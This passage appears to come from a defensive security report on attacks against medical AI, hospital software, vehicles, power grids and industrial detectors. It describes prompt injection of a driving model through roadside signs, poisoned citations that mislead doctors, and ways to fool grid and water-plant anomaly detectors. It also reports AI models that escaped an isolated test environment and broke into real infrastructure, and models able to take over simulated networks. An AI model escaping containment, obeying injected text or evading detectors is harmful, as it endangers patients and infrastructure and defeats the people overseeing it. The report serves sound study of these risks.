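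This stubbornness would help against a hostile system, but it also leads doctors to ignore good advice. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested both orders with 70 US doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 85% on written cases when the AI answered first and 82% when they answered first, but the difference was not significant. Without AI, they scored 75%.

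Everett and colleagues also found that the AI's answer depended on the doctor's. In a sample of cases, the AI's answer included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them, and 3% of the time when it had not. The developers had told the model to analyse the case independently, but it didn't reliably do so. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should keep the doctor's answer out of the model's input. This would also prevent a compromised model from tailoring its arguments to what the doctor already believes.

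If doctors record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's result, investigators who later suspect an attack can also use these records to look for patients whose doctors changed a correct diagnosis after seeing the result.

### Showing sources and reasons

Many medical AI assistants cite the documents behind an answer so that the doctor can check it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested one with 46 physicians in dermatology. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw the assistant's answer and citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

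In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the assistant's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not control how convincing the citations were, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. But an attacker who can plant a false guideline in the assistant's document collection can supply a citation that does support the wrong answer.

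Explanations have a similar weakness. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports an earlier experiment in which about 450 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73% on their own and 61.7% with a deliberately biased model. When the model also explained its predictions, accuracy was still 9.1 percentage points below the unaided level, even though the explanations pointed to irrelevant features, such as body fat as a sign of heart failure.

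*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites research showing that an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking the answer easier than accepting it. A link to the exact blood result may make checking that easy, but a reference to a long guideline probably won't.

### A second model and a warning

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial that used other models to check an AI's advice. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's usual benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average rating from three models of different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the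 group without this information (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The physicians saw both pieces of information together, so the trial can't show how much the other models contributed. It also left those models uncorrupted. If they all receive the same poisoned note, they may accept the same false claim, as most members of the Llama medical teams often did.

General training in AI does not seem to be enough for clinicians to reliably catch faulty advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Those given sound ChatGPT advice scored 84.9% on six cases, while those given advice with errors in three of the six scored 73.3%. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, but about 70% of physicians in both groups did, according to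 NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have prevented some errors.

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, an earlier mammography pilot, researchers tried to influence radiologists' attitudes to AI beforehand and found no significant difference between the groups. None of these experiments tested a specific warning that a system might be under attack. Such a warning would probably have more effect, but it could also make doctors reject correct results, much as radiologists who knew about forged scans began to doubt authentic ones.

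### What review still prevents

Clinicians correct a lot of bad advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose an optimal one 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the recommendation. When the advice was poor, they often improved it by choosing a similar treatment with a different amount of fluid or blood-pressure medication.

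They did not perform significantly better than physicians without AI, who achieved 47.1%. They also chose the exact treatment the AI recommended more often than unaided physicians did, whether the advice was good or poor. The model was imperfect but not designed to mislead, and it did not argue with them. Those differences may explain why these physicians resisted bad advice better than those in the neurocritical experiment.

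Having a physician review the AI's output still seems useful, even though Everett and colleagues found that their AI alone scored at least as well as doctors who used it, because that comparison assumes an uncompromised model. With a physician in charge, about half of the targeted neurocritical decisions were harmful, whereas nearly all of them presumably would have been if the adversarial assistant had made them alone. Review should be even better at stopping crude attacks, such as a backdoor that produces gibberish. Fogliato and colleagues also found that seeing the AI's results first had little influence on findings that were critical for the animal, perhaps because the radiologists took more care over them.

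A hospital can also combine what many doctors notice. Two of the 225 physicians suspected manipulation, or about 0.9%. If every doctor independently had that chance, the probability that at least one of 100 doctors would suspect it is

1 − (1 − 2/225)¹⁰⁰ = 59%

Reports of anything unusual would be a faster signal. Among physicians who made a harmful decision, 49 of 190 reported something, so the probability of at least one report from ten such physicians is

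1 − (141/190)¹⁰ = 95%

Busy doctors may report fewer problems than study participants do. Ordinary software faults would also produce reports, so someone has to collect and investigate the reports. Relying on these reports works best against an attack that affects many patients. If the attacker targets only one patient, the hospital may depend on one doctor deciding to check the original evidence.

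## Attacks on hospital software and the speed of AI-assisted hacking

There appears to be no public, confirmed case of an attack on a diagnostic model in clinical use. Researchers have altered scans, poisoned training data and planted false notes, but only in experiments. A real attack might look like an ordinary mistake, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

Attacks on the software around the model are common. The security company Forescout counted 461 public claims of ransomware attacks on health-care providers worldwide between January and August 2026, almost two a day, according to Help Net Security's *Medical devices patients rely on most are least prepared for quantum attacks* (2026). Such claims usually come from the criminals, who may exaggerate and may not name victims that pay quickly.

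Some attacks reach medical devices too, but the evidence is poor. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of Healthcare Organizations Report Medical Device Cyber-Attacks* describes a survey of 551 health-care professionals, 24% of whom reported attacks that affected devices in the past year. RunSafe Security, which ran the survey, sells protection for such devices. TechTarget's *Medical device security improves, but cyberattacks remain pervasive* adds that RunSafe used an online polling service and that all the respondents helped decide which devices to buy. The respondents may not know what caused a device to fail. More than half said they used AI-enabled devices, but neither article mentions an attack on an AI model.

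### What ransomware does to patients

In June 2024, the criminal group Qilin attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. Hospitals could no longer match blood to patients as quickly as usual, so they used more type O, which is safe for most people, and the NHS appealed for donors. NHS England counted 10,152 postponed outpatient appointments and 1,710 postponed procedures at the two most affected hospital trusts.

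One patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly during the disruption. The trust's investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result. The attack therefore contributed to the death, but nobody has shown that the patient would have survived without it.

*Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) used records from Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, to study how ransomware attacks on hospitals affected patients. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from about 3 in 100 to 4 in 100. The researchers estimated that attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. That estimate leaves out younger patients.

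Attacks also affect neighbouring hospitals. *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, from the US government health research funding agency ARPA-H, attributes an 81% increase in cardiac arrest cases to ransomware but gives no source. The figure matches a study of hospitals near a San Diego health system that criminals attacked in 2021. Those hospitals treated 38 cardiac arrests during the attack, up from 21 in the period before it, probably because ambulances brought them patients who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The figure therefore does not mean that ransomware caused 81% more people to have a cardiac arrest.

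Diverting patients to another hospital is more dangerous when that hospital is far away. CSC 2.0's *Healthcare Cybersecurity Needs a Check Up* (2024) points out that rural hospitals have less money for security and that their patients live farther from an alternative. Even large organisations can struggle to recover. A US health official estimated that the 2024 attack on the hospital group Ascension cost up to $1.6 billion, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025).

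### How a model fails when its servers fail

Attackers can make a diagnostic model unusable without reaching its server. If they encrypt the PACS, no new scans reach the model. If the hospital disconnects from the internet to contain the attack, a model in a supplier's cloud keeps running but receives no scans from the hospital. If the reporting software is down, the model may finish its analysis without anyone seeing the result, as happened after ordinary network failures at the US group that measured liver fat.

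Suppose a stroke alert depends on six parts: the scanner, the network, the PACS, the model's server, the login system and the worklist. If each works 99% of the time and they fail independently, the alert works

0.99⁶ = 94%

of the time. During an attack, the failures are not independent, because an intruder who has an administrator's password can encrypt several of these systems in one night.

A missing alert can also mislead staff. On many worklists, a scan without an alert could mean that the model found nothing or that it never received the scan. Staff who rely on the alerts may assume the model found nothing. A hospital can reduce this risk by marking scans the model never received as "not analysed" and by practising how to prioritise them without the software.

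After a hospital restores its servers, it should check the model's weights, its threshold and the stored scans against clean copies before turning the alerts back on, because the intruder may have changed them. It then has to run the model on the scans that arrived during the outage.

### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit, a working way to abuse it, used to require rare skills. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could surpass all but the most skilled people at both. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Anthropic did not release it to the public. TechTarget's *Health-ISAC* reports that the company gave about 40 organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix flaws before attackers had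 a similar tool.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. The model started with access to the network and had to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

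The test network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say how well it would do against well-defended ones. A small hospital with old equipment and no security staff at night may resemble the test network more than a bank does.

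In May 2026, Health-ISAC, through which health-care organisations share threat information, warned that such tools would spread worldwide by late 2026 and make sophisticated attacks easier. It compared Mythos to Cobalt Strike, a program that has let defenders simulate break-ins since 2012. Criminals began using Cobalt Strike against hospitals and other targets, and Health-ISAC, Microsoft and the program's owner made little progress against this misuse until 2023.

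### What has changed since April 2026

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon also completed the 32-step test, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that some early comparisons used the older, weaker version, which is why some people saw little difference between Mythos and GPT-5.5.

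AISI also estimates the length of security tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human. In November 2025, it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The exact rate is uncertain because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them.

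Anthropic has also widened access. By June 2026, it had added about 150 organisations in 15 countries, including some in health care, to Project Glasswing, according to the security vendor Aviatrix. By then, the model had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity.

Criminals have begun to use AI for the same work. In May 2026, Google reported a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had generated. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. IANS's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit in Active Campaign* (2026) links the exploit to a group that attacks for money. IANS says attackers have long automated such work and that AI mainly makes it faster.

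AI models have broken into real systems during tests. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes an incident that OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed in 2026. During an authorised test with relaxed safeguards, models escaped their isolated environment and used a series of real vulnerabilities to break into working infrastructure. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by Claude models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). None of these incidents is known to have harmed a hospital, but they are better evidence of models' ability to attack real systems than a simulation is.

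In August 2026, more than 100 technology and security companies published a joint letter about a coming surge in AI-enabled attacks. Clearwater's *Why Healthcare Can't Wait to Rethink Patching and Incident Response* reports that the letter listed health care among the most exposed sectors. Many signatories sell products that hospitals would buy in response, so the number of signatures adds little to the evidence from tests and incidents.

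### Where the 491-day figure comes from

The argument that security must keep pace with AI capability combines two claims: that better AI makes attackers faster, and that hospitals give more capable medical AI more access, so an attacker who compromises it can do more harm.

How much attackers' speed matters depends on how quickly hospitals install patches. Jim O'Neill, then deputy US health secretary, said in August 2025 that patching a vulnerability in health care can take an average of 491 days, compared with 60 to 90 days in most other industries (CyberScoop, *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*). Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* attributes the same figures to Jennifer Roberts, a director at ARPA-H.

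Siemens Healthineers repeated the 491-day figure in June 2026 when it announced a patching project funded by ARPA-H. The announcement (Hodson, 2026, *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Contract*) cites Miles Brundage's policy essay *Operation Patchlight*, which appears to have taken the number from slides that ARPA-H presented in 2024. Both repetitions seem to trace back to ARPA-H, so they are not independent confirmation.

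None of these later accounts explains how the 491 days were measured. The count could start when a flaw becomes public or when the manufacturer releases a patch, and it could cover all hospital equipment or only certain devices. ARPA-H's *UPGRADE*, which describes the agency's patching programme, makes the more cautious claim that health-care technology "can take over a year to patch at scale".

An average can also hide large differences. If a hospital patched 80% of its devices in 60 days and the rest after about six years, the mean would be

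0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 2,215 = 491 days

This hospital would need to deal with a few very old machines, but a hospital that took 491 days on each device would need to change its whole process.

Cobalt's *Healthcare Industry Takes 8 Months to Resolve Half of Serious Vulnerabilities* gives very different repair times depending on the measure. Cobalt sells penetration tests, in which security experts try to break into a customer's systems. Its health-care customers took a median of 58 days to fix a serious flaw, but about eight months to fix half of all serious flaws. Both figures can be correct if the median counts only flaws that customers eventually fixed, since they had fixed just 57.4%. The figures cover flaws found in tests, not patches for medical devices, so they neither confirm nor refute the 491-day figure.

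There is better evidence about why patching is slow. *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues, 2022) examines 132 delayed patching tasks at an Australian state health agency and the company that patched its 1,500 servers. The most common cause was poor coordination between teams, and most delays occurred during installation. In one example, staff planned to replace an outdated web browser within a week, but it took 11 months, partly because they were waiting for someone to approve a price quote. Because the study included only delayed tasks, it can't show how long a typical patch takes.

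Medical devices probably run more outdated software than servers do. Forescout analysed more than 2.5 million devices at over 50 health-care providers, including their versions of SSH, the software that administrators use for secure remote access. Among devices with SSH, 50% of ordinary computing devices had a version new enough to support encryption designed to resist quantum computers, compared with 6% of medical devices.

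### How much faster exploits matter

If a hospital installs a patch T days after a flaw becomes public, and attackers have a working exploit after E days, the hospital is exposed for T − E days. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Mean Time to Breach* puts the average time to an exploit at five days in 2024, down from 32 in earlier years. The table shows what would happen if AI cut that time to one day.

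| Time to patch | Exposure if the exploit takes 5 days | Exposure if it takes 1 day | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 491 days | 486 days | 490 days | 0.8% |
| 60 days | 55 days | 59 days | 7% |
| 7 days | 2 days | 6 days | 200% |

Faster exploits therefore matter most to organisations that patch quickly. A hospital that takes 491 days to patch is already exposed for nearly all of that time, so four more days of exposure barely change its risk. Patching in 60 days would help it far more, because that would remove 431 days of exposure.

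If a few very old machines are raising the 491-day average, most of the hospital's devices belong in the second row of the table, where faster exploits matter somewhat more. Internet-facing servers may belong in the third row. Attackers are getting faster, but their speed is not the biggest concern for hospital equipment that is updated slowly.

### More flaws and more attackers

AI may increase the number of exploitable flaws much more than it increases the exposure from each one. The average number open at any time is the number that appear per year multiplied by the exposure in years. If attackers develop exploits for 12 flaws a year in a hospital's equipment, and each takes five days to exploit and 491 to patch, the hospital has

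12 × 486 / 365 = 16.0

exploitable flaws on an average day. Cutting the exploit time to one day raises this only to 16.1. If AI also doubles the number of flaws that attackers can exploit, it rises to 32.2. With the same doubling, a hospital that patched in 60 days would have only 3.9.

These calculations begin when a flaw becomes public, but the flaw is usually much older. *Cybersecurity vulnerability analysis of medical devices purchased by national health services* found that vulnerabilities in medical devices became public an average of 3.2 years after purchase. During those years, the main protection was that few people had the skill and patience to look for the flaws. A criminal with a capable model could find such a flaw before the manufacturer knows about it, when no patch exists.

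The number of attacks also depends on how many people can use an exploit. If twice as many groups are able to attack hospitals, and there are twice as many flaws to exploit, there could be up to four times as many attacks. The real increase would probably be smaller, because ransomware groups also have to negotiate with victims and launder the money, and AI may not speed up that work as much. Many groups would also be attacking the same poorly protected hospitals.

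Attackers may not need new flaws. John Riggi, a security adviser to the American Hospital Association, said in an AHA statement that they most often exploit well-known, unpatched vulnerabilities in internet-facing systems. A group that already has many old flaws to use gains little from a model that finds another. AI helps it more by doing the work that follows a break-in, such as the 32 steps in AISI's test. That work previously required an experienced person for each victim.

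### More access for medical AI

The harm an attacker can do through an AI system depends on what the system has access to, no matter how fast anyone patches it. An attacker who controlled only LungIMPACT's priority alerts could have changed the order in which staff read X-rays. An attacker who controls an assistant that can order drugs and message patients could harm patients directly, even if the assistant is no easier to compromise.

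A 2026 attack on the medical technology company Stryker shows how much damage an attacker can do through an account with broad access. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the Iranian-sponsored group Handala got into an administrator account for Intune, a tool that manages a company's computers and phones, and wiped tens of thousands of devices. Intune can erase devices because administrators sometimes need to. The attack did not involve medical AI, but a hospital AI assistant with permission to change thousands of medication lists would carry a similar risk.

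A more capable model doesn't automatically have more access. A hospital can use a very capable model to draft letters without letting it send them, and a weak model can do great damage if it controls an infusion pump. Security therefore has to match the permissions a hospital grants, which it can limit, more than the model's abilities. In practice, hospitals will probably grant more permissions as models improve, because people are tempted to remove the approval step when an assistant is right more often.

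A hospital's dependence on an AI model is harder to limit than the model's ability to change records. If a better model leads the hospital to employ fewer radiologists, or leaves its radiologists out of practice, an outage will do more harm even if the model can't change any records.

### Defenders have the same tools

In August 2025, ARPA-H and the US defence research agency DARPA announced the winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams built systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software. The organisers had planted 63 flaws. The systems found 54 and patched 43, in an average of 45 minutes and at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws and provided patches for 11. (CyberScoop's percentages are lower because the organisers first gave the number of planted flaws as 70.)

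AI-written patches still need testing. Aviatrix describes an August 2026 study in which the security company 1Password had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write 6,080 patches for six vulnerabilities. Only 46% fixed the problem, and many of the others introduced new flaws or were easy to bypass. The result may depend heavily on which six vulnerabilities the company chose, but a manufacturer still could not safely send such patches to ventilators without checking each one.

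Writing the patch is also a small part of the delay. If a manufacturer cut that work from 30 days to 45 minutes, a hospital that had waited 491 days in total would still wait about 461. Faster patching by manufacturers can increase the danger for hospitals that are slow to install patches, because attackers compare the old and new versions of a program to find out what was fixed. AI makes this easier. Once a patch for any of the 10,000 flaws found through Project Glasswing is public, attackers could use it to work out how to attack hospitals that have not installed it.

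The most useful defensive AI for hospitals may therefore be software that helps them install patches. ARPA-H's UPGRADE programme plans to build detailed simulations of hospital equipment so that staff can test an update without taking a real machine out of use. The Siemens project, with a first-phase budget of $6.9 million, will simulate patients and staff moving through a hospital to find the least disruptive time for each update. If these tools work, they could shorten the 491 days. But the announcements only describe plans, and a simulation would not solve the problem of an unapproved price quote, as in Dissanayake's example.

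### Basic precautions and the cost of delay

After testing Mythos Preview, AISI recommended ordinary measures such as installing updates regularly, controlling who has access, configuring systems securely and keeping logs. These measures work against both human and AI attackers. They also address weaknesses that attackers can use without Mythos or an exploit. For example, an attacker can simply connect to an imaging server that requires no login, and Handala needed only an administrator account for its attack.

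Security measures can harm patients too. In *Slow security in a hospital doesn't stop attackers, it stops doctors* (Zorz, 2026), the computer scientist Evangelos Markatos says that hospitals should put availability and integrity first, because an emergency physician may need a laboratory result within minutes. If a new login step takes 30 seconds and a doctor logs in 40 times a shift, the doctor has 20 fewer minutes per shift for patients. Staff under such pressure may share passwords or leave computers unlocked, which could make the hospital less secure than before.

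*Operational disruption in healthcare associated with software functionality issue* describes a security patch that disrupted work at a health-care organisation. Hodson reports that clinical staff delay updates because they fear this kind of disruption. Their caution is reasonable for a ventilator in use, but less so for a spare workstation, so a single update deadline for every device would be a mistake. If an old device can't be patched, engineers can isolate it from the rest of the network.

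Markatos recommends faster authentication and single sign-on, which lets a doctor log in once for several systems. He argues that if a control fails in an emergency, the hospital should redesign it rather than blame the people who bypassed it.

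## Learned components in vehicles, power grids and industrial plants

A diagnostic model usually gives its result to a person, who decides what to do with it. In a car or a water plant, a model's output may move machinery before anyone has looked at it. Attackers can alter these models' inputs much as they can alter a scan. But the changes may be easier to detect, because a car often has several sensors covering the same road, and false measurements from a power grid may be inconsistent with the physical laws that govern it.

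### Altered road signs

Many cars detect road signs with a neural network that processes pictures from a camera behind the windscreen. An attacker can hide a stop sign from the network by computing an adversarial pattern on a substitute model, printing it as a sticker and putting it on the sign. The pattern has to work from many distances and angles, so it is much bolder than the faint noise in an altered medical scan. An attacker can also put up a poster that makes the network detect a sign where there is none.

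*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack on a commercial system. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such attacks work on cars in general. They tried three published hiding attacks on four recent car models from best-selling brands, using stop signs and speed limit signs. Only 2 of 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, sign and car succeeded (6.67%), compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Both involved stop signs and the same car, and both worked in all three runs. The researchers drove at 5 miles per hour on sunny afternoons, so the results may not hold at normal speeds or in the rain.

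Three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had passed it, even if it had been out of sight for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, the attack has to work every time the car could detect it. Suppose there are ten such moments, and the sticker works with a probability of 90% at each, independently of the others. The sign stays hidden with a probability of only

0.9¹⁰ = 35%

Memory has the opposite effect on a fake sign, because the sign has to fool the car only once. If it has a 10% chance of doing so at each of ten independent moments, it succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

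But memory can't fully explain the low success rate, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks and the car that the stickers fooled had it.

### False lidar signals

Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. An attacker with a stronger laser can overwrite the returning pulses to create a false obstacle or hide a real one.

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues describe a roadside device they built that finds a car's lidar with an infrared camera and keeps a laser aimed at it from up to 110 metres away. As a car approached at 60 km/h, the device hid a pedestrian from the detection software in at least 96% of measurements until the car was 20 metres away. The researchers give 20 metres as the braking distance at that speed, excluding the driver's reaction time. A person was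 driving and the pedestrian stood beside the lane, so the test did not measure whether the attack would cause a collision.

They then attacked a vehicle driving itself with Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle stopped 7 metres from an inflatable car when it wasn't under attack, but hit the car at 5 km/h when it was. In another test, at 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that didn't exist.

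Some newer lidars vary the spacing of their pulses so they can recognise their own pulses. The researchers designed an attack for these lidars too, and report that it hid the pedestrian 50% of the time at 20 to 30 metres and 60 km/h. But at that distance the software detected the pedestrian only 49% of the time without an attack, so the attack seems to have added nothing there. It worked better farther away.

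Ordinary mirrors can also deceive lidar. If a pulse travels 5 metres to a mirror and then 3 metres to a wall, the lidar records an obstacle 8 metres away in the direction of the mirror. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used about $60 worth of mirrors to make obstacles appear in or disappear from lidar data, and caused false emergency braking in a real vehicle running Autoware.

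### From a fooled sensor to a crash

An error in one camera image often has no effect on how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a study in which attacks that made a detector miss more than 70% of objects could still fail against a full driving system. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and explain why:

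- The car may combine its sensors, so the camera can still detect an object that is missing from the lidar data.
- Tracking software follows each object over time and tolerates an occasional miss, so the attacker has to keep fooling the detector as the view changes.
- A false object usually has to appear close to the car's path to cause hard braking, and lidar is harder to fool at close range.

Only 4 of the 59 attacks on detection or localisation in the review had been tested against combined sensors, so the danger to vehicles that use them may be higher or lower than the results suggest. Combining sensors doesn't guarantee safety, because some attacks on lidar make its false data dominate the combined result. The driving software can also magnify an error. If it predicts that a falsely detected vehicle 40 metres away will cut in, the car may brake hard even though no false object has appeared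 nearby. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) proposes an attack designed around the whole driving system, so the failures of older attacks offer limited reassurance.

Vehicles that use vision-language models are also open to prompt injection. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed signs with written commands in the camera's view. The attack succeeded in up to 81.8% of cases against the driving model DriveLM and in at least 87% of a small set of real-world tests with a robotic vehicle. In one scene with pedestrians crossing, DriveLM ignored a sign reading "Proceed" but obeyed it after the researchers changed the sign's colours. Carmakers can't control what people hold up beside a road in the way that a hospital can restrict who adds documents to a record.

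### False measurements in a power grid

Grid operators can't measure everything directly, so software estimates the state of the grid from many meters and checks whether the readings agree. Suppose 100 megawatts flow into a junction and two lines carry away 60 and 40. If an attacker changes the 60 reading to 50, the readings no longer balance and the software raises an alarm. But if the attacker also changes the 100 to 90, the readings balance again and this check doesn't detect the attack.

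In a simplified model of a whole grid, the readings are z = Hx + e, where x is the state of the grid, H describes how the meters depend on it, and e is measurement noise. An attacker who adds Hc to the readings produces

z + Hc = H(x + c) + e

The falsified readings are exactly those the meters would give if the true state were x + c, so the consistency check can't detect the change. The attacker needs access to all the affected meters and, in the standard version, knowledge of H. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (2026) describes an attack that instead learns approximate physical relationships from some sensors' past readings.

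Learned detectors are meant to catch what this check misses. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, trained one on electrical measurements and network traffic. They measured its performance with macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed attacks against false alarms. The detector scored 0.96 when the training and test sets both mixed recordings from all times, but 0.88 when they tested it on recordings made later than the training data. Two adversarial attacks reduced the score to 0.67 and 0.34.

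Those two attacks changed the detector's input in ways that would be infeasible on a real grid. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) explains that false readings must obey the grid's physics and still cause the intended harm, so methods that easily fool image classifiers may fail. The pixels in a chest X-ray don't all have to obey a comparable law. Hoque and colleagues still found the same kind of vulnerability when their simulated attack obeyed the grid's physics.

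Attackers can also change readings slowly, so that a detector that predicts each value from recent ones adapts to the false trend. In a simulation of a larger grid, Hoque and colleagues falsified an estimated voltage angle by 0.02 degrees per step, and this kind of detector caught 14% of the attacks. A test that checked whether the combination of values across the grid was normal caught 48%, and it caught every attack at 0.05 degrees per step.

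Attackers can also target the demand forecasts that operators use to decide which power stations to run. The forecasting models often take temperatures from outside weather services. *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019) describes how an attacker could distort the forecasts by making small changes to those temperatures, without knowing the model's weights. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) extends the problem to restoring power after an outage, when a false forecast could lead operators to reconnect more customers than the grid can supply. Like a referral letter from another clinic, the weather feed is information that the organisation relies on but doesn't control.

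### Hiding an attack on a water system

Industrial plants use anomaly detectors to flag abnormal equipment behavior. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker who is already disrupting a water system and wants to hide the disruption.

The detector is a neural network that learns to compress a set of normal sensor readings and then reproduce them. It reproduces abnormal readings poorly, so the software raises an alarm when the error

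(1/n) · Σ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)²

passes a threshold. Here xᵢ is the reading from sensor i, x̂ᵢ is the network's reproduction of it, and n is the number of sensors.

Replaying old, normal readings to hide the disruption failed unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the sensors, because replayed readings can contradict live ones. For example, if replayed tank levels from yesterday show the tank filling while today's flow meter shows no water going in, the combination is abnormal even though each reading is plausible.

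The researchers therefore designed attacks that preserve these relationships. An attacker who knows the detector can adjust the readings they control until the error falls below the threshold. An attacker who doesn't know the detector can record normal traffic, train a similar network on it, and use that network to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones within milliseconds. On data from a water distribution testbed with 82 sensors, falsifying the readings of four sensors reduced the detector's recall (the share of abnormal readings it flagged) from 0.68 to 0.12. The researchers also ran their attacks in real time on an industrial testbed.

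Authenticating every sensor's signal, like signing a scan, would prevent this attack between the sensor and the detector, but old equipment often can't authenticate signals. Authentication also would not protect a detector corrupted during training. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) cites work in which researchers poisoned the model that sets an alarm threshold.

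### What the security agencies recommend

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies ask operators to understand AI's risks, consider whether they need it, assign clear responsibility for it, test it, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

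CISA and ASD's ACSC write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and falling back to ordinary automation or manual control if the AI fails. They warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem may escalate before operators notice. They also prefer sending data out of the plant's network for analysis, so that the AI system doesn't give attackers a permanent way in. Their guidance is voluntary and includes no tests of how well these measures work.

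### How the sectors compare

The table gives rough judgements for typical cases.

| | Diagnostic imaging | Road vehicle | Power grid | Industrial plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a person to step in | Often hours or days; minutes for a stroke | About a second at speed | Hours for a forecast; almost none for some faults | Often minutes or hours |
| Independent physical checks | A repeat scan, blood test or biopsy, if someone orders it | Other sensors watching the same road | Many meters whose readings must agree | Linked sensors and manual gauges |
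| Safe stop | Easy to switch off the model and read scans without it | Possible, but risky in fast traffic | Easy to switch off a forecaster, but not the grid | Usually possible, sometimes only in stages |
| When harm becomes visible | Sometimes months or years later | Usually at once | Seconds to hours | Minutes to days |

If an attack hides a pedestrian from a car's detection system, a passenger can't realistically correct the error in time, because a car at 60 km/h covers 20 metres in 1.2 seconds. A radiologist has far more time to catch a false "normal" result but may have no reason to check it, because nothing contradicts a convincing result unless someone orders another test.

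Delayed harm also gives an attacker more time. If a backdoor hides one cancer a week and the first affected patient returns after a year, about 52 patients will have received a false result by then. A carmaker would probably hear about a crash the same day, though finding the cause might take longer.

### Interlocks and a medical equivalent

An interlock is a simple rule-based limit that the model cannot override. In a water plant, a float switch can cut power to a pump when the tank is full, whatever the control software commands. The switch works even if an attacker has complete control of the model, as long as the switch has its own sensor and a setting the model cannot change.

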